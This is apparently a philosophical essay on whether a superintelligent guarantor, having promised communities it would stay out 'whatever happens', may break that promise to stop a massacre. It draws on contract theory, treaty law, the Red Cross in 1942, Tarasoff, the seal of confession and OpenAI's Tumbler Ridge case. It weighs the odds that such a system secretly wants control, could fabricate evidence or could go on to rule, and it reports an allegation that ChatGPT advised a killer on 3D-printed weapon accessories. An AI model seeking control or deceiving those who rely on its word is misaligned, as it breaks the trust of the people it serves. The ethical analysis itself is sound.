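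The risk to each resident may look acceptable. Suppose the chance of a massacre is *q*, and that it would kill 8,000 of the 100,000 residents. Each person's chance of dying is then 0.08*q*. If *q* is one in a thousand, that is 1 in 12,500, which is lower than an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. Many people would accept that risk in order to live without fear of a superintelligence.

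They could also choose a promise with an exception for atrocities, which would remove the risk and preserve nearly all of the Valley's independence. The best reason to refuse the exception is that the guarantor might abuse it. Let *r* be the extra chance that the exception leads to a disaster as bad as death for every resident. The unconditional promise is safer if *r* is greater than 0.08*q*, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster would be enough. But the words "whatever happens" would hardly stop a guarantor prepared to invent a massacre as a pretext for taking over the Valley, so *r* is probably very small.

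Rawls thought people behind the veil should choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad, rather than rely on such odds. A guarantor could be treacherous under either promise, but only the unconditional promise prevents an honest guarantor from saving people. The chance of turning out to be a killer makes no difference, because the promise would give a killer only the freedom to murder, and few people would give up their own protection for that. Someone who did not know whether she could leave the Valley would also want a way out before agreeing to anything.

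Even if everyone would have agreed, they did not actually agree. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, but that does not entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Doctors do rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted, but only until the patient wakes up and tells them. The dissenters and the woman calling from the cellar have already told the guarantor what they want.

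### Adults who want no guardian

A promise not to intervene is most likely to be valid in a smaller community. Suppose 300 adults move to an island. They have no children, any of them can leave by boat at any time, and each has read an honest estimate of the dangers. They believe that a life in which a superintelligence always steps in is not fully their own, just as some climbers would see no point in climbing with a rescue helicopter overhead. They know that one of them might turn violent. Each asks the superintelligence to stay away even if someone tries to murder her, and each can withdraw the request by saying so.

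It would be condescending to overrule people who have given up protection for their own good. If one of them kills another in her sleep, the guarantor can fairly deny that it wronged the victim by staying away. She knew what she was refusing and never withdrew her refusal, so she has no claim to protection that competes with the guarantor's promise to stay away.

The islander's refusal does not change the killer's guilt. In *R v Blaue* (1975), an English court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who had stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, although she died after refusing a transfusion. The islander's refusal also has less force against a rescuer than Malette's card had, because a transfusion goes into the patient's body, whereas disabling a murderer's weapon does not touch the person it saves. She can give up her right to complain if the guarantor does nothing, but it is less clear that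 she could complain if it stopped the murder. The guarantor might still have reasons to stop the murder that she cannot waive, such as the danger the killer poses to others.

Suppose a gunman is threatening ten islanders and one of them calls for help. The guarantor should disable the gun even if the other nine still want the guarantor to stay away. The nine lose some of the life they came for, but they never had a right to preserve it by letting the tenth die.

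The islanders can therefore validly obtain only a promise to leave each of them alone until someone asks for help or a child is in danger. A guarantor could keep that promise on the island for years without having to act, but in the Valley it would have to act as soon as the killing began.

### Why neither side may make the promise

These limits lead to an argument against making the Valley's promise at all, whether or not anyone ever dies because of it:

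1. Only the person in danger, or someone with authority to act for her, can give up her claim to be rescued from a massacre.
2. The assembly has no such authority over children, dissenters or people who call for help.
3. It would be wrong for the guarantor to let people who still have this claim be massacred when it could easily save them.
4. A promise to stay out "whatever happens" commits the guarantor to doing exactly that if a massacre occurs.
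5. Nobody may promise to do something that it would be wrong to do.
6. Nobody may accept a promise that gives up other people's claims without authority from them.
7. So the guarantor may not offer this promise, and the assembly may not accept it.

The argument leaves open whether the promise binds once made. Its fifth premise has support from Liberman, who thinks it is permissible to make a promise only if the promised action and the means of carrying it out are permissible. Liberman finds it perverse to take on an obligation to do wrong, and compares someone who does so to a person who joins the army hoping to receive immoral orders. People also tend to do what they have promised, so promising to do wrong makes the wrong more likely. That worry is greater with a superintelligence that always keeps its word.

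The fourth premise is easier to attack, because the guarantor hopes that there will never be a massacre. Almost any promise could turn out to require something wrong. Keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch could mean driving past a car crash without stopping to help. Making such a promise isn't wrong, because people understand that it has exceptions like this.

Liberman thinks that a promise can be permissible even if the promisor can foresee an excuse for breaking it. Suppose a farmer called MacDonald promises to give his daughter the farm, although the government may take the land for a highway first. He can do so in good faith if his daughter knows about the risk. But suppose he doubts his own willpower, for instance because his friends might jeer at him until he gave the farm to his son instead. His promise would then show either too little commitment or an unrealistic view of himself.

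Liberman mainly discusses people who doubt that they will keep their promises, while the guarantor doubts whether keeping its promise will be permissible. But a massacre is more like the highway than the jeering friends, because it comes from outside and gives the guarantor a more important duty. The guarantor could therefore sincerely promise to stay out while warning the assembly that it would step in to stop a massacre. It could not also promise to stay out "whatever happens", because it would be promising to do something wrong if it meant those words, and deceiving the assembly about what it most wanted to know if it secretly planned to break its word in a massacre.

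If an atrocity is very unlikely, it is reasonable to leave massacres out of a promise, but the low odds don't justify explicitly ruling out a rescue. A bank guard who promises never to open the vault at night has made an ordinary promise. If he adds "even if a child is locked inside", he has promised something terrible, even though children almost never get locked in vaults.

A low chance of a massacre may not stay low, because the guarantor promised to stay out forever. A chance of one in a thousand each year rises to almost 10% over a century. If the guarantor made the same promise to a thousand communities, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a massacre, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. If Pavlopoulos is right that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide once there is a serious risk of one, a state that promises to stand by when the risk is already serious could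 be in breach on the day it makes the promise.

However, Liberman accepts that it can be right overall to make a bad promise, for example to a contract killer at the door who will leave only if someone promises to tell him when the neighbour gets home. Similarly, if the assembly had threatened to start a war unless it received an unconditional promise, the guarantor might have been right to make the promise without intending to keep it in a massacre. The threat would still be a poor reason for keeping it.

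### What treaty law would make of it

Treaty law was written for states rather than machines, but it has rules both about third parties and about agreements that nobody may make. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention (FCDO text), a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State" without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. The same idea applies in the example of Anna and Ben, who cannot settle between themselves what Anna owes Carla. But in treaty law the minority is not a third party, because a state's government acts for everyone in it. Article 34 therefore gives the 8,000 no direct protection against their own assembly.

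Article 53 is more useful to them, because it limits what even willing parties can agree to. It makes a treaty void "if, at the time of its conclusion, it conflicts with a peremptory norm", meaning a rule that the community of states accepts cannot be set aside by any agreement. *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), by the International Law Commission, a UN body that helps to codify international law, describes a case that somewhat resembles the Valley. The Saramaka, a community in Suriname whose ancestors had escaped from slavery, had agreed with the Netherlands to capture other escaped slaves and return them. In *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that this agreement would be void if it were a treaty. The escaped slaves had not agreed to it, and no agreement between the Saramaka and the Dutch could make returning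 them lawful.

However, the Saramaka promised to take part in slavery, while the guarantor promised only to do nothing. The International Court of Justice has said that the prohibition of genocide is certainly a peremptory norm, so a pact to commit genocide would be void. A pact not to stop a genocide conflicts with a peremptory norm only if the duty to prevent genocide is also peremptory. Lawyers disagree about whether it is, and *The prevention of genocide as a Jus Cogens norm* examines the question. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms doesn't settle it, because the list includes the prohibition of genocide but doesn't define the scope of any norm.

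The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) records that some members drafting Article 53 suggested including examples of void treaties. One was a treaty "contemplating or conniving at" acts such as the slave trade, piracy or genocide, which would cover a pact to stand by during a genocide. The commission neither adopted nor rejected this example. It left every example out of the article, partly because naming some cases might cause misunderstandings about the others.

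The 2022 text also requires states to cooperate, by lawful means, to end serious breaches of peremptory norms. A promise never to help end a genocide is hard to reconcile with this duty. But the duty concerns breaches by a state, and the militia is not a state. Barber, in *Cooperating through the General Assembly to End Serious Breaches of Peremptory Norms*, also finds that international law gives states little guidance on how to fulfil it. The argument would be weaker if the militia's killings were crimes against humanity rather than genocide. *Operationalizing Obligations to Prevent Mass Atrocities* explains that the duty to prevent varies by crime and is clearest for genocide.

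There is thus a good argument that Article 53 would void a pact not to stop genocide, but the law is not settled. Even without Article 53, two members of the Genocide Convention could not use a private agreement to free themselves from the duty to prevent genocide. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows members of a treaty to change it among themselves only if the change leaves the other members' rights intact and does not undermine the treaty's purpose. An agreement to ignore genocide would plainly undermine the purpose of the Genocide Convention. A state that honored such an agreement would still be responsible to the other members for standing by.

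If Article 53 did apply, the Valley's residents would lose even the sensible parts of their agreement, because under Article 44 a treaty that is void for this reason is void as a whole. By contrast, the International Law Commission says that a promise one state makes on its own creates no obligation that conflicts with a peremptory norm, which seems to leave the rest of the promise in force. The commission also wants other rules interpreted, as far as possible, consistently with peremptory norms. On that approach, "whatever happens" could cover riots, bad laws and rigged elections, but not genocide.

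This interpretation would also save time. Under the commission's recommended procedure, a state that thinks a treaty is void should notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. The wait can be shorter in an emergency, but an objection from another party could delay the process for a year or more. Most of the killing at Srebrenica took four days. If the promise never covered genocide, the guarantor can act at once without declaring anything void, though the assembly then has to trust the guarantor's reading of the promise.

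## What is lost if the guarantor breaks its word

The guarantor may have been wrong to promise to stay out whatever happened, and the promise may not bind it on the morning of the massacre. Breaking the promise could still do harm, and that is the best remaining reason for the guarantor to stand by. If it has made the same promise to a thousand communities, they will all hear that it intervened in the Valley, and some may conclude that its word no longer protects them.

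### The value of an unconditional promise

A bank that returned deposits unless it found a better use for the money would have few customers, however wise its managers were. People value some promises because the other side will not reconsider them, and this matters most when nobody could stop the other side from changing its mind. Applied to the guarantor, the argument is:

1. People in the protected communities cannot resist the guarantor or check its reasoning.
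2. They can therefore feel safe only if it follows a rule that they can check without trusting its judgement.
3. "It never acts here" is such a rule, but "it acts here whenever it judges that best" is not.
4. If the guarantor stops one massacre, people will know that it acts whenever it judges that best.
5. Every community then loses its sense of safety, and these communities contain far more people than the 8,000.
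6. So the guarantor should keep its promise.

The second premise has some force, because if the guarantor never acts, even a small intervention is a clear sign that something has changed. But that warning is worth less to people who could do nothing about the change.

The fourth premise is weaker, because stopping a massacre is also consistent with a much narrower rule, that the guarantor acts only to stop mass killing. People could check fairly well whether it follows that rule. A massacre leaves witnesses, and the militia's lists and the bodies from the first village would show why the guarantor acted.

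### How much one rescue would reveal

Still, a rescue would give people more reason to suspect that the guarantor wants control, and defenders of the promise are right to count this as a loss. Suppose that before the massacre people think there is an 80% chance that the guarantor will keep its promise in every case, a 15% chance that it would break the promise only to stop an atrocity, and a 5% chance that it wants control and will use any excuse to intervene. The rescue rules out the first possibility. The other two remain in the ratio 15 to 5, so the chance that it wants control rises from 5% to 25%.

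Much then depends on what the guarantor does next. If a guarantor that wanted control would leave the Valley straight after the rescue only one time in ten, the ratio becomes 15 to 0.5 once it has left, and the chance that it wants control falls to about 3%, lower than before the massacre. A patient guarantor might leave in order to seem harmless, and then its departure proves nothing. But it might also let the massacre run its course for the same reason, so standing by would not prove much either.

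Standing by can also destroy trust. Minorities in other communities would learn from the Valley that the guarantor will watch them die. They may have trusted it to stay out of their politics, but may also have trusted it not to be indifferent to them.

### The Red Cross in October 1942

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and delivers relief in wartime. It depends on governments to let it in, so it usually raises abuses with them in private. Bugnion, then an ICRC director, said in his 2002 address *Dialogue with the past* that the organisation's senior officials undoubtedly knew of the Nazi genocide by the summer of 1942.

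That summer the ICRC drafted a public appeal on the conduct of the war. It covered the bombing of civilians, the blockade, the treatment of certain prisoners of war, and the deportation and massacre of civilians. According to Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period*, 21 of the Committee's 23 members supported an appeal that autumn, but the Committee decided against one at its meeting on 14 October.

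Bugnion gives several reasons why the meeting decided against the appeal. Even its keenest supporters thought it would change nothing. Members feared for the ICRC's work with prisoners of war, and some did not want to embarrass the Swiss authorities. Philipp Etter, a member of both the Swiss government and the Committee, helped to turn the meeting against it.

The ICRC had a lot to lose. Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, describes it as essential to delivering parcels to Allied prisoners, most of them held by Germany. The American Red Cross alone sent more than 200,000 tonnes of goods during the war. The ICRC's members may have overestimated the danger, though, since the Allies also held German soldiers prisoner, which gave Germany reason to let the parcels through.

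In 1988 the historian Jean-Claude Favez, who had full access to the ICRC's archives, concluded that the organization should have spoken out. Jacques Moreillon, the official who had hired him, doubted that an appeal would have helped the Jews. JTA's *Red Cross admits failing to save Jews during war* also quotes Moreillon as writing that the ICRC's information in October 1942 was "mostly indirect and incomplete", which is hard to reconcile with Bugnion's account.

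The ICRC's governing assembly later went further in *The Nazi genocide and other persecutions* (2006), which accepts that the organisation "did not do everything in its power" and expresses regret. It mainly criticises the ICRC's leaders for making no determined private protests to the leaders of Germany and its allies until the last months of the war. They had considered a small relief operation and a public appeal, but neglected everything in between. The assembly thought they should have protested even if they doubted it would work. Bugnion likewise considers the timidity of the private protests a worse failure than the public silence.

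The ICRC has kept its policy of confidentiality. When critics objected to its public silence over abuses in Ukraine, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, replied that giving up confidentiality would reduce its work elsewhere, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Silent Failure of the International Committee of the Red Cross*. But in a published policy the ICRC reserves the right to take other measures if private talks fail, including publicly condemning a government if the violations are major and repeated, reliable evidence establishes them, and publicity would help the victims. Governments that admit its delegates therefore know in advance that its discretion has limits.

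### Therapists and the duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

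Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It admitted that therapists often predict violence badly, but thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings.

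Justice William Clark predicted in his dissent that the ruling would increase violence, because dangerous patients would avoid treatment or hide their intentions. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced such duties at different times and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This is one study, and many differences between states are hard to control for. But if the estimate is right, damaged trust led to more deaths than the warnings prevented.

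### The seal of confession

A Catholic priest who hears a confession makes a stricter commitment than a therapist. The federal court's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from a case in Washington State, sets out the Church's rules. A priest may not reveal a confession for any reason, and even the person who confessed cannot release him from secrecy. A priest who directly breaks this secrecy is automatically excommunicated.

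In May 2025 Washington State added clergy to the professionals who must report suspected child abuse, with no exception for confession. A priest who kept silent would have risked 364 days in jail and a $5,000 fine. The state's Catholic bishops sued before the law took effect. They said they would disobey it, and that it would discourage people from confessing.

In July, the court blocked the law as it applied to confession. In October, it made that block permanent in its *Stipulated Motion to Enter Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment and Order* (2025), which the state had agreed not to appeal. Clergy must still report abuse they learn of outside confession, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

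The court objected that Washington had treated priests worse than comparable people. It did not hold that the seal of confession matters more than a child's safety. The judge noted that the legislature had removed the exemption for clergy while expanding one for people who provide legal representation (quoted in Religion Clause, 2025). A law with no exemptions might have had a better chance of being upheld.

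The bishops' prediction about confession is a better defence of the seal than the ruling. An abuser who knows that the priest must call the police will probably not confess, so breaking the seal might protect very few children after the first cases. It would also end the priest's chance to persuade the abuser to stop or to go to the police. But keeping the seal may leave a child to suffer abuse that a single report would have stopped.

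### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI faced a similar choice in June 2025, when its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide (eWEEK, *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

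Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against OpenAI, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before alerting police. She also stressed users' privacy. Edelson also quotes the company's worry that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person.

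In a letter sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would refer the case, and she said it would have referred this account under the new criteria. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and, because the killer had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who come back.

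In April, OpenAI published an exception to users' privacy in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In October it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and would publish its first safety report in early 2027 (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. Rijo (2026) objects in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. It is impossible to tell from the number alone how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many others stopped confiding in the chatbot.

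Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI was at fault. Lawsuits allege that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued the company in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court had ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

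The company may also have been more than a bystander. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a November media report alleging that ChatGPT advised the killer on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If that is true, the company's product helped with the preparations, and respect for privacy does not justify that help.

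### Why the guarantor has less to lose

All these institutions had to weigh the people in immediate danger against everyone else who relied on their silence or restraint. The guarantor has to do the same, but it can achieve very different things by breaking its word.

| Who had to decide | What silence or restraint protected | What a breach could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The Red Cross | Access to prisoners of war | A protest that Germany could ignore |
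| A therapist | Patients' willingness to talk | A warning to the victim or the police |
| A priest | People's willingness to confess | A report to the authorities |
| OpenAI | Users' privacy | A referral to the police |
| The guarantor | Communities' confidence that it will stay out | An end to the killing |

Breaking its word would not make the guarantor less able to save people, because it can detect and stop the next massacre even if every community distrusts it. The Red Cross, by contrast, could lose access to a hundred camps by speaking publicly about one, and a therapist whom patients no longer trust will not hear about the next threat. The guarantor also doesn't have to guess whether the militia is serious, as a psychologist or a reviewer at OpenAI must.

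One difference between a superintelligence and a priest bound by the seal of confession favours keeping the promise. A superintelligence that breaks its word might go on to rule the country, which nobody fears of a priest. A breach that would be a minor scandal in a human institution could therefore frighten millions of people.

### Putting numbers on trust

Suppose the thousand communities have 100,000 residents each, or 100 million in total, and militias will attempt ten massacres of 8,000 people each over the next century. If the guarantor stops them all, it saves 80,000 lives. Suppose it also intervenes fifty times when it should not, by mistake or because somebody has staged an emergency, and each of these interventions does as much harm as twenty deaths. That harm is equivalent to 1,000 deaths, so the net benefit is 79,000 lives.

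People who no longer trust the guarantor might refuse its medicine or even start a war against it. The table shows this harm as an added risk of death for each resident.

| Added risk of death for each resident | Expected deaths from lost trust | Net result of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 78,000 lives saved |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 69,000 lives saved |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 21,000 lives lost |
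| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 921,000 lives lost |

The harm from lost trust decides the result because it applies to 100 million people. The result changes at a risk of about 1 in 1,270. Mistaken and staged emergencies matter much less. Even with no loss of trust, it would take 4,000 of them, or 400 for every real massacre, to cancel the benefit.

That number is easier to judge with a particular disaster in mind. Suppose a war against the guarantor would kill a million people. Stopping massacres would then do more harm than good only if it made such a war at least 7.9 percentage points more likely. An increase that large seems unlikely if the guarantor disables a militia's weapons and leaves, since few communities would go to war to keep the freedom to massacre people. But nobody has seen how people react to a superintelligence that breaks its word, and Edwards's estimate is a reason not to dismiss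 the effects of lost trust.

The table also leaves out the trust that the guarantor would lose by standing by. Ten massacres that it could have stopped might frighten people more than ten rescues. Only the difference between the trust lost by intervening and the trust lost by standing by should count. If standing by destroys more trust, concern for trust is another reason to stop the massacre.

Some philosophers would reject this kind of sum. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, and a woman whom the militia is about to shoot has a far stronger objection than someone elsewhere whose risk of dying rises by one in a thousand. His method makes it harder to justify leaving her to die by citing a small risk to each of many people.

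### An exception stated in advance

The guarantor could have avoided most of this problem by promising to stay out unless an organised group had begun to kill at least fifty people, and then only to disable the killers' weapons and leave. Stopping the massacre would then keep the promise. People elsewhere would have less reason for alarm, because a guarantor that always kept its word would also have intervened. If they had thought there was a 5% chance that it wanted control, and otherwise expected it to keep to these terms, the rescue itself would leave that chance at 5% instead of raising it to 25%.

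The exception also removes several other objections. The promise could not embolden the militia, and the assembly would not be giving away the protection of children and dissenters. The guarantor would not have to mislead anyone about what it would do in a massacre. People still go to therapy even though therapists tell them at the start of treatment that confidentiality has limits.

The guarantor would decide for itself whether a massacre had begun, and there would be no time for an independent body to approve the rescue first. It could publish its evidence afterwards for outsiders to examine, but a superintelligence might be able to fabricate that evidence. An absolute promise, with no exception for massacres, would not stop a guarantor willing to invent one, but the guarantor would no longer have a respectable excuse for breaking its word.

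A stated exception might also give people a reason to create emergencies. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that the prospect of outside intervention encouraged rebels in Bosnia and Kosovo to start uprisings that provoked massacres of their own people. Other scholars dispute how much that prospect influenced the rebels. A faction in the Valley might provoke the militia to get it disarmed. The guarantor could limit the damage by acting as soon as the killing started and disarming the provokers as well, so that neither side gained from the provocation.

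A militia could evade the threshold by killing forty people at a time, or by starving a village instead of shooting anyone. The guarantor could add up related killings and count deliberate starvation, but each added rule gives it more to interpret. Exceptions can also widen, as OpenAI's did when it relaxed its criteria for going to the police. That change may well have been right, but a community that fears a superintelligence could reasonably insist that nobody widen the guarantor's exception without the community's consent.

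The loss of privacy is the hardest to avoid. To know when a massacre begins, the guarantor must keep watching the Valley, just as OpenAI must scan conversations to find the dangerous ones. If its promise were absolute, the guarantor could also promise not to watch. It could watch only for gunfire and mass graves, but then it would learn of some massacres too late to save everyone.

On the morning of the massacre, it is too late to add an exception to the Valley's agreement. After the rescue, the guarantor can still tell the other communities that it makes an exception for massacres. It should do so, because leaving "whatever happens" in their agreements would deceive them if it intends to stop massacres there too.
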